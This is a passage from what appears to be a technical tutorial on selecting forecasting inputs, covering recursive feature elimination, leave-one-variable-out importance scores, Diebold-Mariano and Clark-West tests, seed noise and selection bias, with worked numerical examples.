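*Subject-Adaptive Sparse Linear Models for Interpretable Personalized Health Prediction* (2025) omits each candidate input in turn, explicitly compares the smaller regression with the current one using an F-test, also on the training data, then removes the least significant input and refits. Outside forecasting, Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, recompute every full and reduced fit after each deletion. They stop when all the remaining deletion losses are positive after a correction for noise.

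The exchange-rate study by Kodeih and colleagues does measure errors on later data, in rolling windows, but it removes variables in a preset order. When inputs are correlated, that order determines which variable appears more important. In the running example, removing the variables in the order $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ gives recorded losses of 0.0975 for $x_1$ and 3.0625 for $x_2$. Starting with $x_2$ instead gives 0.0624 for $x_2$ and 3.0976 for $x_1$. Recursive elimination at least bases the order on the data.

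### Evidence that rescoring helps

*Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) gives the most detailed comparison of recursive and fixed rankings. It scores variables by permutation importance, the rise in a trained model's error after shuffling one input. The fixed procedure computes the scores once, with all the variables present, and deletes the lowest-scoring variables first. The recursive procedure recomputes the scores after each deletion, using a new forest trained on the remaining variables.

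They first illustrated the difference with two highly correlated variables that were the best individual predictors, four weaker predictors that were independent of each other, and some irrelevant variables. In the full forest, both correlated variables scored below all four weaker ones, so the fixed ranking put the better of the two in fifth place. After the recursive procedure deleted one of the pair, the other rose in importance and finished first.

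They then simulated five problems, 100 times each, and compared the test errors of models with only five variables. The error is the fraction of cases misclassified for the first four problems and the mean squared error on a target with variance 1 for the last.

| Simulated problem | Recursive | Fixed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 200 variables, six relevant, little correlation | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| 250 variables in three large correlated blocks | 0.118 | 0.188 |
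| 500 variables, with four correlated blocks of 15 and ten independent predictors | 0.206 | 0.270 |
| 800 variables in 20 blocks, only one relevant variable per block | 0.463 | 0.463 |
| 100 variables, with correlated groups of 5 and 15 (regression) | 0.681 | 0.778 |

Rescoring helped in the three problems where groups of useful variables were strongly correlated. Where correlation was slight, the fixed ranking did a little better with five variables, but the recursive ranking did much better with two. Neither method did well on the problem with 800 variables and only 100 observations. Gregorutti and colleagues conclude that small models always have lower errors with the recursive method, a stronger claim than these results support.

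When each procedure chose its own model size, the errors were about the same in all five problems, but the recursive models were smaller. In the problem with three large blocks, the recursive procedure kept fewer than 20 variables and the fixed one kept about 60.

On real satellite data the gap was much larger. The task was to classify the ground at the centre of a three-by-three square of pixels from four spectral bands per pixel, which gives 36 strongly correlated inputs. With five variables, the recursive procedure misclassified 13 per cent of cases and the fixed procedure misclassified 48 per cent. In 100 runs, the fixed ranking never put any of the nine inputs from one of the four bands among its top ten.

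By contrast, the earlier paper *Application of Breiman's Random Forest to Modeling Structure-Activity Relationships of Pharmaceutical Molecules* (Svetnik, Liaw and colleagues, 2004) found that recomputing the ranking at each step made random forests less accurate. Gregorutti and colleagues object that this finding rests on real data without any analysis of correlation, and that no simulation had confirmed it. In caret, a modelling package for R, recomputing the ranking is optional. Its manual page *Recursive Feature Elimination* cites the loss of accuracy for random forests but adds that recomputing can slightly help when the initial ranking is poor, for instance in linear models with highly correlated inputs.

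Both results are plausible. Each rescoring adds estimation noise, which may outweigh the benefit of updating when there are few observations and the variables are weakly correlated. The case for updating is strong for leave-one-variable-out scores, because near-copies of a variable all score close to zero. None of these experiments used time-ordered data, so the size of the benefit in forecasting remains uncertain.

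### Deleting several variables at once

Analysts often delete variables in batches to save time. *VSURF*, a paper on an R package for variable selection, describes an older strategy that ranks the variables once and then drops 20 per cent of those remaining at each step. If leave-one-variable-out scores are instead updated after each round, starting from 49 variables, dropping a fifth per round until 13 remain and then one at a time takes 277 fits, compared with 1,225 for dropping one at a time throughout.

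Deleting variables in batches brings back the problem that rescoring was meant to solve. In round 1 of the running example, deleting the two lowest scorers together would remove both $x_1$ and $x_2$ and raise the error from 1 to 4.16. Guyon and colleagues also got better results by deleting genes one at a time, but the difference mattered only once fewer than 100 genes were left. They suggest batches for the first few rounds and single deletions after that. When some covariates are obvious near-duplicates, a simple precaution is to keep them in separate batches.

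### A composite variable that goes too early

Recursive elimination is *greedy*, which means it takes the best step available in each round and never restores a variable it has removed. It can therefore discard the best single predictor in the first round.

Suppose two tributaries with flows $s_1$ and $s_2$ join, and a forecaster wants to predict the flow further downstream a few hours later, $y = s_1 + s_2$. Each tributary has an accurate gauge. A third gauge below the junction measures the total with error $d$, so it reads $c = s_1 + s_2 + d$. Let $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ be independent and normally distributed, with variances 1, 1 and 0.1.

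With all three gauges the forecast is perfect. Deleting $c$ keeps the error at 0, because the other two gauges give the exact total. Deleting $s_1$ leaves $c - s_2 = s_1 + d$ as a noisy measurement of $s_1$, and the error is $0.1/1.1 = 0.091$. Deleting $s_2$ gives the same error. The procedure therefore deletes $c$ first, then one of the tributaries, and ends with a single tributary and an error of 1. If it had ended with $c$, the error would have been $2 \times 0.1/2.1 = 0.095$.

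Adding variables instead of eliminating them also has a weakness. A variable's *leave-one-in score* is the fall in error from adding it to a model. A forecaster who started with no inputs and repeatedly added the variable with the highest leave-one-in score would choose $c$ first, and then a tributary.

| Inputs kept | Deleting one at a time | Error | Adding one at a time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
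| Two | $s_1$, $s_2$ | 0 | $c$, $s_1$ | 0.091 |
| One | $s_1$ | 1 | $c$ | 0.095 |

Deletion finds the best pair but misses the best single gauge, and addition does the reverse. No ranking could get both right, because the top two gauges in any ranking include the top one, and here the best pair does not contain the best single gauge. Guyon and colleagues make this point about their own method, which also produces nested sets.

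Trying every subset would avoid the problem, but 13 variables have 8,191 non-empty subsets, and a search that wide easily finds a combination that works only by chance. Guyon and colleagues tried it on leukaemia data, using genes their procedure had already selected. They easily found a pair of genes that classified every training patient correctly in cross-validation but misclassified 13 of 34 test patients. A forecaster who wants a very small model can instead run both deletion and addition and compare the resulting models on later data, which takes less computation.

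### Variables that matter only together

Deletion has a clear advantage when two inputs matter only in combination. Take a target

$$y = uv + 0.5w + \text{noise},$$

where $u$, $v$, $w$ and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Knowing $u$ alone doesn't help, because $v$ is as likely to be positive as negative and the average of $uv$ for any given $u$ is zero.

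A forecaster who adds variables one at a time finds leave-one-in scores of 0 for $u$, 0 for $v$ and 0.25 for $w$. After $w$ is added, the scores of $u$ and $v$ are still 0, so the forecaster stops with an error of 2, although using all three variables would reduce it to 1. Recursive elimination starts from the full model, where deleting either $u$ or $v$ raises the error by 1 and deleting $w$ raises it by 0.25, so it removes $w$ and keeps $u$ and $v$.

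This works only if the model can learn a product. In a linear regression without a $uv$ term, both variables would score zero. Exact cancellation is also unusual in real data. If $u$ averaged 1 instead of 0, $v$ would have a visible effect by itself, and adding variables would find it.

Guyon and colleagues tested a similar case, in which the class depended on two inputs in a two-by-two checkerboard pattern and 50 further inputs were noise. They used a nonlinear version of their procedure that approximates the effect of each deletion without retraining. It picked out the right two inputs in 22 of 30 trials with 30 training examples, and in 28 of 30 with 40 examples. With 100 examples, a classifier trained on the two selected inputs was wrong 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for one trained on all 52.

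The order of removal needs careful interpretation in such cases. Once $w$ is gone, the procedure has to delete $u$ or $v$, and the remaining variable ranks first. That variable is useless alone, with an error of 2.25, while $w$ alone would give an error of 2. Guyon and colleagues say of their own rankings that the variables that survive longest are not necessarily the most relevant individually.

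### When to stop

Eliminating variables until one remains ranks them but doesn't determine how many to keep. Guyon and colleagues said that choosing the number requires a separate criterion, and they regarded finding a good one as an open problem.

The simplest rule is to keep the model with the lowest validation error. An example from caret has 100 observations, five informative inputs and 45 inputs of pure noise. The typical error of a linear regression falls from 4.07 with all 50 inputs to 2.89 with four, then rises to 3.95 with one. The rule therefore selects the model with four inputs, which are all informative, but leaves out the fifth informative input.

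The error curve is often nearly flat over a wide range of numbers of predictors, and the position of its lowest point is then mostly due to chance. The textbook chapter *Recursive Feature Elimination* applies the method to data on Parkinson's disease and finds that the random forest with the lowest error uses 377 predictors, although a version that first removed highly correlated predictors could probably have done about as well with 30. In another run, the procedure selected 128 predictors, which beat only 32 per cent of 100 random sets of the same size. An analyst can run this check on any elimination result, with one extra fit per random set.

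A tolerance rule accepts a slightly higher error in exchange for fewer variables. In another of caret's examples, the lowest error is 1.895 with 15 variables, and the smallest model with an error within 10 per cent of that has five. Ahn used tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 per cent for the drugstore forecasts. With a random forest, the error rose steeply once fewer than 11 features were left. In the running example, a tolerance of 10 per cent keeps $x_1$ and $x_3$, whose error is 6 per cent above the full model's, and a tolerance of 5 per cent keeps all three variables.

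Each model's error should be compared with that of the best model found so far, not with that of the previous step. Ten deletions that each raise the error by 1 per cent raise it by 10.5 per cent in total, but a rule that tolerates increases of 1 per cent would allow all ten if it compared each model only with the previous one.

### Ties and unstable orders

Variables that are exact copies of each other get tied scores. Cho and Joseph give the example of a target $x_1 + x_2$ in which the two inputs are perfectly correlated. Deleting either input does not reduce accuracy, so both score zero and the choice between them is arbitrary. Once one is deleted, the other accounts for the whole target.

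Guyon and colleagues describe a classification problem with five features: two copies of one useful variable and three copies of another. A ranking from the weights of a single fit may put both copies of the same variable on top and miss the other variable. With leave-one-variable-out scores, all five features start at zero. The procedure deletes copies in an arbitrary order, but once only one copy of either variable is left, its score becomes positive and the procedure keeps it. The last two features are therefore always one copy of each variable. The order can differ from run to run, but the selected set contains the same information.

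Near-copies cause almost as much trouble, because chance decides which one scores lower. In the running example, the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by only 0.035. With 100 independent test observations, $x_1$ would score below $x_2$ nearly four times in ten, even if every model made the best possible forecasts. With 1,000 observations, it would still happen about one time in six. When $x_1$ scores lower and is removed first, the final order becomes $x_2$, $x_3$, $x_1$, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ swap first and last place. The forecasts barely change, since the error with two variables is 1.10 instead of 1.06. Guyon and colleagues also found, on real data, that a slight change in the feature set often gave a completely different order.

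Repeating the elimination over several validation periods and seeds shows which places in the ranking are stable. The caret documentation suggests combining the repeated rankings into a consensus, but average ranks can mislead. With three variables, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ each finish first in half the runs and last in the other half, their average rank is second, the same as that of $x_3$, which finishes second every time. Reporting how often each variable remains in the subset at a given size, and which variables replace each other, is more informative. When variables are nearly tied, the forecaster can also decide on other grounds, such as keeping the series that arrives more reliably before the forecast origin.

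## Testing whether a loss of forecast accuracy is real

Two variables can swap places in a ranking by chance because every score comes from a limited number of forecasts. If deleting wind generation raises the error from 100 to 103, the cause may be the lost information or a few unusual weeks in the test period. To judge which, a forecaster needs many forecasts made under realistic conditions and an estimate of how much the score would vary from one period to another.

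### Forecasting from many origins

In a rolling evaluation, the forecaster trains on the first $R$ observations, makes a forecast, moves the forecast origin forward, and retrains, repeating until there are $P$ forecasts to compare with the actual values. Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, describe two ways of choosing the training data. An *expanding window* always starts at the first observation, so the model trains on observations 1 to $R$ to predict $R+1$, then on 1 to $R+1$ to predict $R+2$. A *rolling window* always contains the latest $R$ observations. The expanding window uses more data and so has less estimation noise, while the rolling window gives some protection when relationships change over time. Econometricians often call the expanding window "recursive", a term unrelated to recursive elimination.

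When a model forecasts several steps ahead, its training inputs must end at least one forecast horizon before the forecast is made. A model that predicts demand 24 hours ahead, for example, learns from past inputs paired with the demand 24 hours later. At midnight on Tuesday, the latest complete pair has inputs from midnight on Monday. Inputs from Monday afternoon can't be used because they pair with demand on Tuesday afternoon, which hasn't happened yet.

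Longer horizons also make the errors depend on one another. A 24-hour forecast made at midnight and another made at 1 a.m. are exposed to the same unpredictable changes for 23 hours, so if one misses badly, the other probably does too. Even the best possible forecasts $h$ steps ahead can have errors that are correlated up to $h-1$ steps apart. Suppose demand were a random walk with normally distributed hourly changes, and the operator issued a 24-hour no-change forecast every hour. The average of a year's 8,760 squared errors would be only about as precise as the average of 550 independent ones, so ignoring the overlap would make the estimated standard error about four times too small.

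If the operator forecasts once a day at midnight, averaging the 24 hourly errors from each forecast gives one loss per origin, or 365 values for a test year. These values are much closer to independent than the hourly errors.

### How ordinary cross-validation leaks the future

Ordinary cross-validation divides the data into, say, five parts and tests a separate model on each part after training it on the other four. The first section showed why the analyst shouldn't shuffle the rows beforehand, but even without shuffling, four of the five models train on data from after their test period.

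The leak can distort the importance scores as well as the overall error. With shuffled rows, a flexible model that has the date among its inputs can copy demand from neighbouring training hours. It then relies little on temperature, so deleting temperature raises the error only slightly and temperature's score is too low.

Data preparation can leak future values even when the training and test periods are in the right order. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, found this problem in seasonally adjusted economic data. The standard adjustment smooths each quarter using the quarters on both sides of it, so an adjusted past value depends partly on later values. When they used unadjusted consumption figures, some puzzling correlations with advertising five and seven quarters away shrank substantially. Centred moving averages and interpolation between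 the readings before and after a gap have the same flaw.

### Deletion as a test of Granger causality

Ashley and colleagues wanted to know whether advertising makes people spend more or whether firms advertise more when people spend more. They used a definition of causality that one of them, Clive Granger, had introduced in 1969. A variable $x$ *Granger-causes* $y$ if the best possible forecast of $y$ from all available information is better than the best possible forecast from the same information without the past of $x$.

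This is the leave-one-variable-out score applied to a whole series and its lags. In practice, the forecaster must replace "all the information available" with a chosen list of inputs, and the result holds only for that list. If the list omits a series that drives both $x$ and $y$, $x$ can seem to cause $y$ when it doesn't.

Analysts usually run Granger's test on the same data they used to fit the models. They regress $y$ on its own past, with and without the past of $x$, and compare the residuals. *MixBench-TS* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, uses a measure of this kind to quantify how well one series predicts another. The method assumes stationary series, whose statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, so the benchmark first differences the data to remove trends and seasonal patterns. *MixBench-TS* also notes that the choice of lag length is crucial.

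Ashley and colleagues argued for comparing forecasts on later data instead of relying on in-sample fit. Granger's definition of causality concerns forecasting ability, and a good fit shows only that someone who already knew the fitted relationship could have forecast well. They had also tried many model forms on the same observations, which makes a good fit easy to find.

They had 80 quarters of US data, from 1956 to 1975. They built their models on the first 60 and tested one-quarter-ahead forecasts on the last 20, without re-estimating the models. In one early model of consumption, adding past advertising lowered the error variance by 13 per cent in the 60 quarters used for fitting but raised the mean squared error by 11 per cent in the next 20.

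| Target | Variable added | Test error without it | Test error with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Past advertising | 234 | 222 | −5% |
| Advertising | Past consumption | 722 | 533 | −26% |

The table shows their final models, with mean squared errors in millionths. They judged that the 5 per cent improvement could be due to chance, and concluded that consumption helps to predict advertising but not the reverse. That fits the earlier warning against reading a firm's sales figures as proof that its advertising works. The evidence is thin, however, because with 20 forecasts even a 26 per cent fall in error was significant only at about the 9 per cent level.

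### The Diebold-Mariano test

Ashley and colleagues had to devise an indirect significance test because they knew of no direct one that allowed for correlated forecast errors. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano supplied one in 1995. For each forecast origin, the analyst computes the loss without variable $j$ minus the loss with it:

$$d_t = \ell_t^{(-j)} - \ell_t.$$

The average of these differences, $\bar d$, is the leave-one-variable-out score. The test statistic divides it by its standard error:

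$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma_d/\sqrt{P}}, \qquad \hat\sigma_d^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1} w_k\hat\gamma_k.$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ origins apart. The weights $w_k$ either all equal 1 or decline as $k$ grows, and $h$ is the horizon measured in steps between origins. The test is one-sided because the question is whether deletion makes forecasts worse. The threshold is 1.645, which the statistic should exceed by chance alone 5 per cent of the time.

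Suppose a variable has an importance score of 60 over 365 daily forecasts, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 600. If the days were independent, the standard error would be 31 and the statistic 1.91, which passes the test. If correlation between neighbouring days doubles $\hat\sigma_d^2$, the standard error rises to 44 and the statistic falls to 1.35, so the variable no longer passes.

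The estimate of $\hat\sigma_d$ is unreliable when there are few forecasts and the horizon is long. The documentation from Aptech, a statistical software company, gives a standard correction, which multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{P+1-2h+h(h-1)/P}{P}}.$$

With 100 forecasts and a horizon of 24 steps, the correction factor is 0.77, so a statistic of 2.0 becomes 1.5. This correction isn't enough when the differences stay correlated over long stretches. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) found that the test gradually loses the ability to detect real differences in accuracy as the correlation increases. Past a certain threshold, it also detects differences that don't exist.

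### Why a useless variable should score below zero

The model without variable $j$ is *nested* in the full model, because it is the full model with some inputs removed. This causes two problems for the Diebold-Mariano test.

If the variable is useless, the best possible forecasts with and without it are identical. As the training data grow, the two fitted models converge, and every $d_t$ shrinks towards zero, as does the standard error. Pitarakis (2023), in *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments*, explains that the ratio of the mean $d_t$ to its standard error then no longer follows the normal distribution that gives the threshold of 1.645.

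With limited training data, the larger model also fits chance patterns in the useless variable, as in the earlier example of a negative score. In a linear regression trained on $R$ independent observations, each useless coefficient raises the expected squared error by roughly the noise variance divided by $R$. A useless variable should therefore score slightly below zero on average, so testing whether the score is above zero is too strict.

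### Clark and West's adjustment

Clark and West (2006), in a later version of their paper, estimate the size of this handicap and remove it. Write $\hat y$ for the full model's forecast, $\hat y_{-j}$ for the smaller model's, and $e$ and $e_{-j}$ for their errors. Both models predict the same outcome, so $e = e_{-j} - (\hat y - \hat y_{-j})$. Squaring this and rearranging gives

$$e_{-j}^2 - e^2 = 2\,e_{-j}(\hat y - \hat y_{-j}) - (\hat y - \hat y_{-j})^2.$$

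The left side is the score from one forecast. If the variable is useless, the smaller model's errors are unpredictable and unrelated to the difference between the two forecasts, so the product on the right averages about zero. The squared term is never negative, and subtracting it pulls the score down. Clark and West add it back:

$$f_t = e_{-j}^2 - \left[e^2 - (\hat y - \hat y_{-j})^2\right].$$

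The analyst averages $f_t$ over all forecasts, divides the average by its standard error, and compares the result with 1.645 at the 5 per cent level or 1.282 at the 10 per cent level. For multi-step forecasts, the standard error has to allow for autocorrelation in $f_t$, as in the Diebold-Mariano test.

In one of their simulations, the extra variable was useless and the noise variance was 18. The average score over 5,000 repetitions was −0.24, the average squared difference between the forecasts was 0.25, and the adjusted average was 0.01.

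A test's *size* is how often it detects an effect when there is none, and its *power* is how often it detects a real effect. Clark and West measured size by simulating 48 combinations of data type, sample length and window scheme. The power figures in the table come from a design modelled on monthly stock returns, with 120 training observations and 360 forecasts, in which the extra variable lowers the error by about 5 per cent.

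| | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of a nominal 10% test | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| Median size of a nominal 5% test | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| Power in the stock-return design (10% test) | 3.1% | 19.0% |

The unadjusted test almost never gives a false positive, but it also misses nearly all real effects. The adjusted test detects more of them, but still misses four out of five in the stock-return design. In a design modelled on economic growth, where the extra variable is more informative, the adjusted test detects more than 80 per cent of real effects for most sample lengths.

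The adjusted test is slightly too cautious because its statistic is not exactly normal either. *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models* (Clark and McCracken, 1999) gives the correct threshold for an equivalent statistic. With one extra variable, an expanding window and as many forecasts as initial training observations, a 10 per cent test should use 0.955 instead of 1.282. Clark and West raised the power from 19 to 28 per cent by simulating the threshold. Newer tests avoid the problem in other ways. Pitarakis averages the two models' errors over slightly different stretches of the test period, and *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) adds a small random disturbance to the Diebold-Mariano statistic.

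A variable can pass the adjusted test and still have a negative score. Clark and West forecast US economic growth for the 80 quarters from 1985 to 2004, with and without an index of national economic activity. With a rolling window, the mean squared error was 3.89 without the index and 3.93 with it. The adjustment was about 1, a quarter of the error, and the adjusted statistic was 2.07. So the index contained information about growth, but a regression trained on 67 quarters could not estimate its effect precisely enough to improve the forecasts.

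A forecaster deciding whether to use the index in that regression should go by the score and leave it out. An economist asking whether the index carries any information about growth should use the adjusted test instead. The result of that test also gives the forecaster a reason to try again with more data or a simpler way of including the index.

The adjusted average should not replace the score in a ranking. For the best possible forecasts, the score equals the average squared difference between the two forecasts, so the adjustment doubles it. In the running example, $x_1$ would get 0.195 instead of 0.0975. Clark and West worked out their theory for linear regressions fitted by least squares. The calculation is the same for neural networks and tree ensembles, but the thresholds have less theoretical support.

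### How many forecasts a test needs

*Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2025) compares leave-one-variable-out scores with an alternative, the *generalized covariance measure*. The measure is the average product of two prediction errors, one from predicting $x_j$ from the other inputs and one from predicting $y$ from those same inputs. If $x_j$ adds no information about $y$ beyond the other inputs, the average is about zero.

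They compared each measure's standard deviation with its expected value, since a measure that varies little relative to its size needs fewer observations. Let $\tilde x_j$ be the part of $x_j$ that the other inputs can't predict, $\beta_j$ its coefficient in a linear model, and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. With $n$ independent test observations, the squared ratio for the leave-one-variable-out score is

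$$\frac{\text{Var}(\tilde x_j^2) + 4\,\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}(\tilde x_j^2)/\beta_j^2}{n\,\big[\mathbb{E}(\tilde x_j^2)\big]^2}.$$

The formula for the covariance measure is the same without the 4. For $x_1$ in the running example, a leave-one-variable-out test at the 5 per cent level needs about 116 observations to have an even chance of detecting the variable, and the covariance measure needs about 33. With quarterly data, 116 observations take 29 years to collect, and the test would need more if they were correlated.

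The same algebra helps explain the Clark-West test's higher power. In a linear model with known coefficients, $\hat y - \hat y_{-j}$ equals $\beta_j\tilde x_j$, so the Clark-West average is $2\beta_j$ times the covariance measure and has the same relative precision. An analyst who has already retrained the model without the variable gets the extra power without extra computation.

The covariance measure can also miss a useful predictor. If $y = x^2 + \text{noise}$ and $x$ is symmetric around zero, the covariance is zero even though $x$ predicts $y$ well. Deleting $x$ increases the forecast error, provided the model can learn the square.

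### When relationships break

The tests above work best when the relationship between a variable and the target stays the same. The table shows the score of $x_3$ in the running example if its coefficient changes and the model is trained only once, before the test period.

| Coefficient in training | Coefficient in the test period | Score of $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 in the first half, 0.5 in the second | 0.5 | 0.19 |
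| 0 throughout | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 throughout | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 throughout | 0.5 in the first half, 0 in the second | 0 |

In the last row, the variable improves the forecast for half of the test period and worsens it for the other half, and neither effect is visible in the average. Retraining during the test period would change the scores, faster with a rolling window than with an expanding one.

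A structural break can also give an unrelated covariate a positive score. Suppose demand jumps when a large factory opens, and the covariate happens to rise in the same month. The full model can use the covariate to track the new level of demand, while the smaller model can't adjust until enough new data enter its training window.

Clark and McCracken (2002), in *Forecast-Based Model Selection in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, used this kind of instability to explain why economists often find relationships in fitted data that fail in forecasts. The usual test on fitted data can detect a relationship that existed during any part of the sample, but the result of a test on later forecasts depends on when the relationship existed. They studied whether the gap between long and short interest rates predicts US economic growth, and whether stock prices predict industrial production. Both relationships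 appeared to break in the mid-1980s. Simulations with breaks at those dates reproduced the pattern in the data, which was predictive power in forecasts for 1971 to 1985 and none in forecasts for 1986 to 2000, the more relevant period for someone forecasting next year.

### Importance that changes over time

One way to find such changes is to compute a score for each month or year of the test period and plot the series. Shorter periods give noisier scores. With a year of daily forecasts, each monthly score has a standard error about three and a half times that of the annual score, even if the days are independent.

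Williamson, Moodie and colleagues (2026) developed a formal version for medical records in *Inference on summaries of a model-agnostic longitudinal variable importance trajectory*. They compute the loss of accuracy from omitting a variable at each time point, then summarise the resulting trajectory, for instance by its average over a chosen period, with a confidence interval. They apply the method to the risk of suicide attempts, partly to learn how long a questionnaire answer stays useful. If a variable's importance vanishes after the second visit, a clinic could stop collecting it.

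Their method can account for correlation over time within a patient because the data include many independent patients. A grid operator has data from only one grid, so it can estimate how much a score varies only by comparing different periods in that grid's history.

*The dynamic generalized covariance measure for conditional independence testing* (2025) adapts the covariance measure to single series whose behaviour and relationships with other variables change over time. One proposed use in forecasting is to find the smallest set of signals that makes all the others redundant at all times.

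### Noise from random seeds

The Diebold-Mariano test measures how much the score depends on the test period. It treats the two sets of forecasts as fixed, so it doesn't account for the variation from retraining the same neural networks with different seeds.

The variation between seeds depends on the data and the horizon. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025) reports results for a forecasting network trained with five seeds. On one dataset from an electricity transformer, the mean squared error at a horizon of 720 steps was 0.468, with a standard deviation of 0.013 between seeds. On weather data, the standard deviation was never above 0.001.

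If the standard deviation is 0.013 per run and each model is trained once, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 0.018. Averaging five runs of each model reduces this to 0.008. A score must then exceed about 0.016, or 3.5 per cent of the error, to be distinguishable from seed noise, and many covariates reduce the error by less than that.

*A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) found that the variation between seeds was negligible next to the variation between models in 918 experiments. But those models had different architectures, whose errors can be far apart, while a model with one variable deleted is usually much closer in error to the full model. Gaps between competing models can be just as small. In *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (2026), two models had errors of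 0.255 and 0.256 on one dataset, each with a standard deviation of 0.003 between seeds.

The simplest check is to retrain the full model with new seeds, keeping every variable. The spread of the resulting errors shows how much accuracy varies when nothing has been removed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language models, uses this as the control for every comparison and reports that the spread between training runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote.

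Analysts should report variation across both test windows and random seeds. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) gives intervals over test windows and separate results for three seeds. In each of its 12 comparisons, the best architecture was the same for every seed, although the sizes of the errors varied.

### Choosing variables and reporting accuracy on the same period

Even a correct test misleads when the forecaster runs it many times and reports only the best result. If 20 useless variables each have a 5 per cent chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

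In *Beyond Coefficients*, Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026) applied the Diebold-Mariano test to a neural network that forecast 16 indicators of democracy in 139 countries, removing one indicator's contribution at a time without retraining. There are 240 possible links from one indicator to another, so about 12 would pass at the 5 per cent level even if none of them improved the forecasts. The paper recommends stricter thresholds, such as the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests and here gives about 0.0002. The link from equal protection to suffrage had a p-value of about 0.000000015, well below that threshold.

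Recursive elimination involves many more comparisons, and it picks the set of variables with the lowest measured error, which biases that error downward. Suppose ten candidate sets all have a true error of 100, and chance moves each measured error by about 2. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the ten will be about 97 on average. The apparent improvement of 3 is due to chance, and the chosen set's error on new data will average 100. Candidate sets that share many variables have correlated errors, so the bias is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

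To keep variable selection from biasing the final accuracy estimate, the forecaster can divide the history into three periods. The forecaster trains on the first, uses the second to run the elimination and choose the stopping point, and uses the third only once, to report the chosen model's accuracy and its variables' scores. While moving through the third period, the forecaster can keep retraining on past data but can't change the variables or settings. If a disappointing result leads the forecaster to change the variables, the third period has become part of the selection, and only newer data can give an unbiased estimate.

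Holding out data for both selection and testing takes a large share of a short series. Ashley and colleagues held out 20 of their 80 quarterly observations for testing, and later wrote that they would divide the data more evenly next time because 20 forecasts gave such imprecise results. They had no separate selection period. Adding one of 20 quarters would have left only 40 for fitting, fewer than the 60 they thought necessary.

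Longer series have a seasonal version of the problem. The electricity benchmark by Kaljevic and colleagues used six months for validation, only half of the yearly cycle. An elimination run on the summer half could discard a variable that matters only for heating. A forecaster can avoid this by running the selection as a rolling evaluation over the last full year or two before the final period, though this leaves less training data for the earliest forecasts.

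After recording the chosen model's accuracy on the final period, the forecaster can retrain the model on the whole history, including that period, so the deployed model loses no data.

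## What the score means when inputs are correlated

In the running example, $x_1$ scores much lower than $x_3$, even though $x_1$ has the larger coefficient, because $x_1$ is correlated with $x_2$. A significance test shows only whether a score is more than noise, so it doesn't explain this gap. For a linear model, a short formula gives the exact effect of the correlation on the score.

### The formula for a linear model

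Suppose the best possible forecast is $\mu = \beta_1x_1 + \dots + \beta_px_p$. A model without $x_j$ can still estimate $x_j$ from the other inputs. Write $\nu_j$ for the best such estimate. The best forecast without $x_j$ then has $\beta_j\nu_j$ in place of $\beta_jx_j$, and its other terms stay the same. The two forecasts differ by $\beta_j(x_j - \nu_j)$. Under squared error, the score is the average squared difference between the forecasts, so

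$$\text{score}_j = \beta_j^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[(x_j-\nu_j)^2\big].$$

The second factor is the variance of $x_j$ that the other inputs can't predict. Verdinelli and Wasserman call the first factor the variable's intrinsic importance and attribute the second to feature correlation. For two normally distributed inputs with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the formula becomes

$$\text{score}_1 = \beta_1^2\,(1-\rho^2).$$

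In the running example, $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$, so the score of $x_1$ is $1 \times 0.0975$ and that of $x_2$ is $0.64 \times 0.0975 = 0.0624$. The other inputs don't predict $x_3$, so its score is its full squared coefficient, 0.25.

| Correlation with the other input | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a variable with coefficient 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.0975 | 0.0199 | 0 |

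An input that exactly duplicates another scores 0, however large its coefficient. If the operator feeds the same temperature series into the model twice, deleting either copy doesn't change the forecast error, even if temperature drives most of the demand.

Moderate correlation with one other input has little effect on a variable's score, but moderate correlation with several inputs can together make the variable redundant. Suppose four regions have independent loads with equal variances, and the model receives each region's load and the national total. The total has a correlation of only 0.5 with each region's load, but the four loads determine it exactly, so it scores 0. A table of pairwise correlations would not show this redundancy.

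Two inputs can make each other redundant even when their correlation is zero. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) gives an example in which one input is the square of another whose values are symmetric around zero. Suppose an operator supplies both the temperature's difference from 18 degrees, which is negative on cold days, and the square of that difference, and demand depends only on the square. Both inputs score 0. Deleting the square doesn't increase the error, because a flexible model can compute it from the difference, and deleting the difference doesn't increase the error either, because demand doesn't depend on its sign.

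### Why forecasting inputs overlap

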